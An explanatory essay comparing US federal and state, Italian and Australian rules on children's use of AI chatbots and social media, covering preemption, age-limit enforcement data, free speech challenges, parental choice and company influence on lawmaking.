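The SAFE KIDS Act is the closest to California's law. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), the bill would require audits every year, while California requires them every two years. It would also ban all advertising to children, whereas California allows age-appropriate adverts based on the current conversation. A national rule can be stricter than the leading state's, so even one that states could not exceed would not always weaken protection.

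The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that supporters call it a floor and that it leaves out language overriding state AI laws. Yet 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. Senator Maria Cantwell argued that social media companies could use it to get cases against them dismissed, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). The sections on lawsuits matter as much as whether the bill is a floor, because a law can let states write stricter rules and still make them harder to enforce.

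A Senate committee advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

The White House wants to override state AI laws more broadly. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told officials to propose a national framework that would do this but leave state child safety rules alone. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration was offering to support federal child safety and age-verification laws in return for blocking state AI laws.

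The effect of such a deal on Adam's Law would depend on how Congress words the exception. An exception for "child safety" could protect the law's time limits but let companies challenge its audits as general AI regulation. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by listing the kinds of state rules that the exception protects.

### Italy's consent rule and Australia's age limit

Some countries have tried to control who may use a product at all. Since October 2025, Italian law has required children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI. From 14, teenagers can consent for themselves to the use of their personal data, as long as the company explains that use in terms they can understand.

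The rule lets each parent decide whether to agree. But to apply it, a company has to know that a user is 13 and that the adult who clicks "I agree" is her parent. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no effective age checks.

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media is better evidence than any chatbot law of what happens when a country enforces an age limit. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but there are no fines for children or parents. Platforms may combine several kinds of age check, but they can't make a government identity document the only option.

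By mid-January 2026, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. But about seven in ten parents whose children had used Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the limit said their children still had accounts, according to figures published in March by the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

Both figures can be right. If a girl had four accounts and the platforms removed three, the number of removals would rise by three, but she would still have an account. Other children may have opened new accounts with a false age. The share of children who still have an account is therefore a much better measure of enforcement than the number of accounts removed.

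The regulator responded by investigating several large platforms. It could do so because the law puts the duty on a few companies, and a country can impose fines large enough to matter to them. A school could not have achieved even the partial result.

To assess whether the limit improves children's lives, the eSafety Commissioner has commissioned an evaluation that will follow more than 4,000 children and their families for at least two years. The law also requires an independent review. Because the limit started nationwide, the evaluation has no unaffected Australian children of the same age for comparison. Researchers could compare children just below 16 with those just above, but children in the two groups are often friends, so limiting one group also affects the other.

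An age limit for chatbots would probably be harder to enforce than one for social media, because people can use some chatbots without an account, and AI is now built into search engines and word processors. It would also relieve less peer pressure, because chatbots probably create less of it.

Australia regulates chatbots separately. Since March 2026, its industry codes have required companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm content from minors. Much like Adam's Law, the codes target the harm itself and leave teenagers some access.

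### Free speech, family differences and company influence

Trade groups and civil liberties organisations argue that some of these laws restrict speech. Zach Lilly of NetChoice, which represents technology companies, told Roll Call that any bill that treats legal speech as inherently harmful violates the First Amendment. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

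It is less clear how far the First Amendment protects what a chatbot says. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so the court never gave a final answer. Rules about design, such as switching off notifications, will probably be easier to defend than rules about which ideas a chatbot may express to a 16-year-old.

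Others object that central rules override parents. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticises a one-size-fits-all federal mandate for how teenagers use AI. Two families with 15-year-olds might reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should remember last week's conversation.

California's approach partly addresses this because parents can change the default settings, so families lose less than they would under a uniform rule. But only families with linked accounts have that choice. A teenager whose parents refuse to link an account, or who cannot safely ask them to, must keep the strictest settings until she turns 18.

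Companies also help write these laws. OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed rival California ballot measures on children's AI safety, then joined forces in January 2026. By April the question had returned to the legislature. The California Chamber of Commerce, in *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), called the bill an important step but opposed it unless legislators amended it. OpenAI supported the law that Newsom signed.

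A company can have honest reasons for supporting a rule that binds it. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (2026), said that companies generally prefer all their competitors to face the same requirements. Otherwise, a company that spends money to protect children would be at a disadvantage to one that does not. But the same rule can favour large companies. If compliance cost $2 million a year, OpenAI could easily pay, while a ten-person start-up might have to close.

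Exemptions are a more direct concern. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. Legislators may need a company's engineers to explain what is technically possible, but they don't have to let the company decide which products the rules cover. Committees could publish every exemption a company requests, and its reasons, before they vote. Parents' groups and outside engineers would then have time to check whether children could still use the same chatbot under another name.
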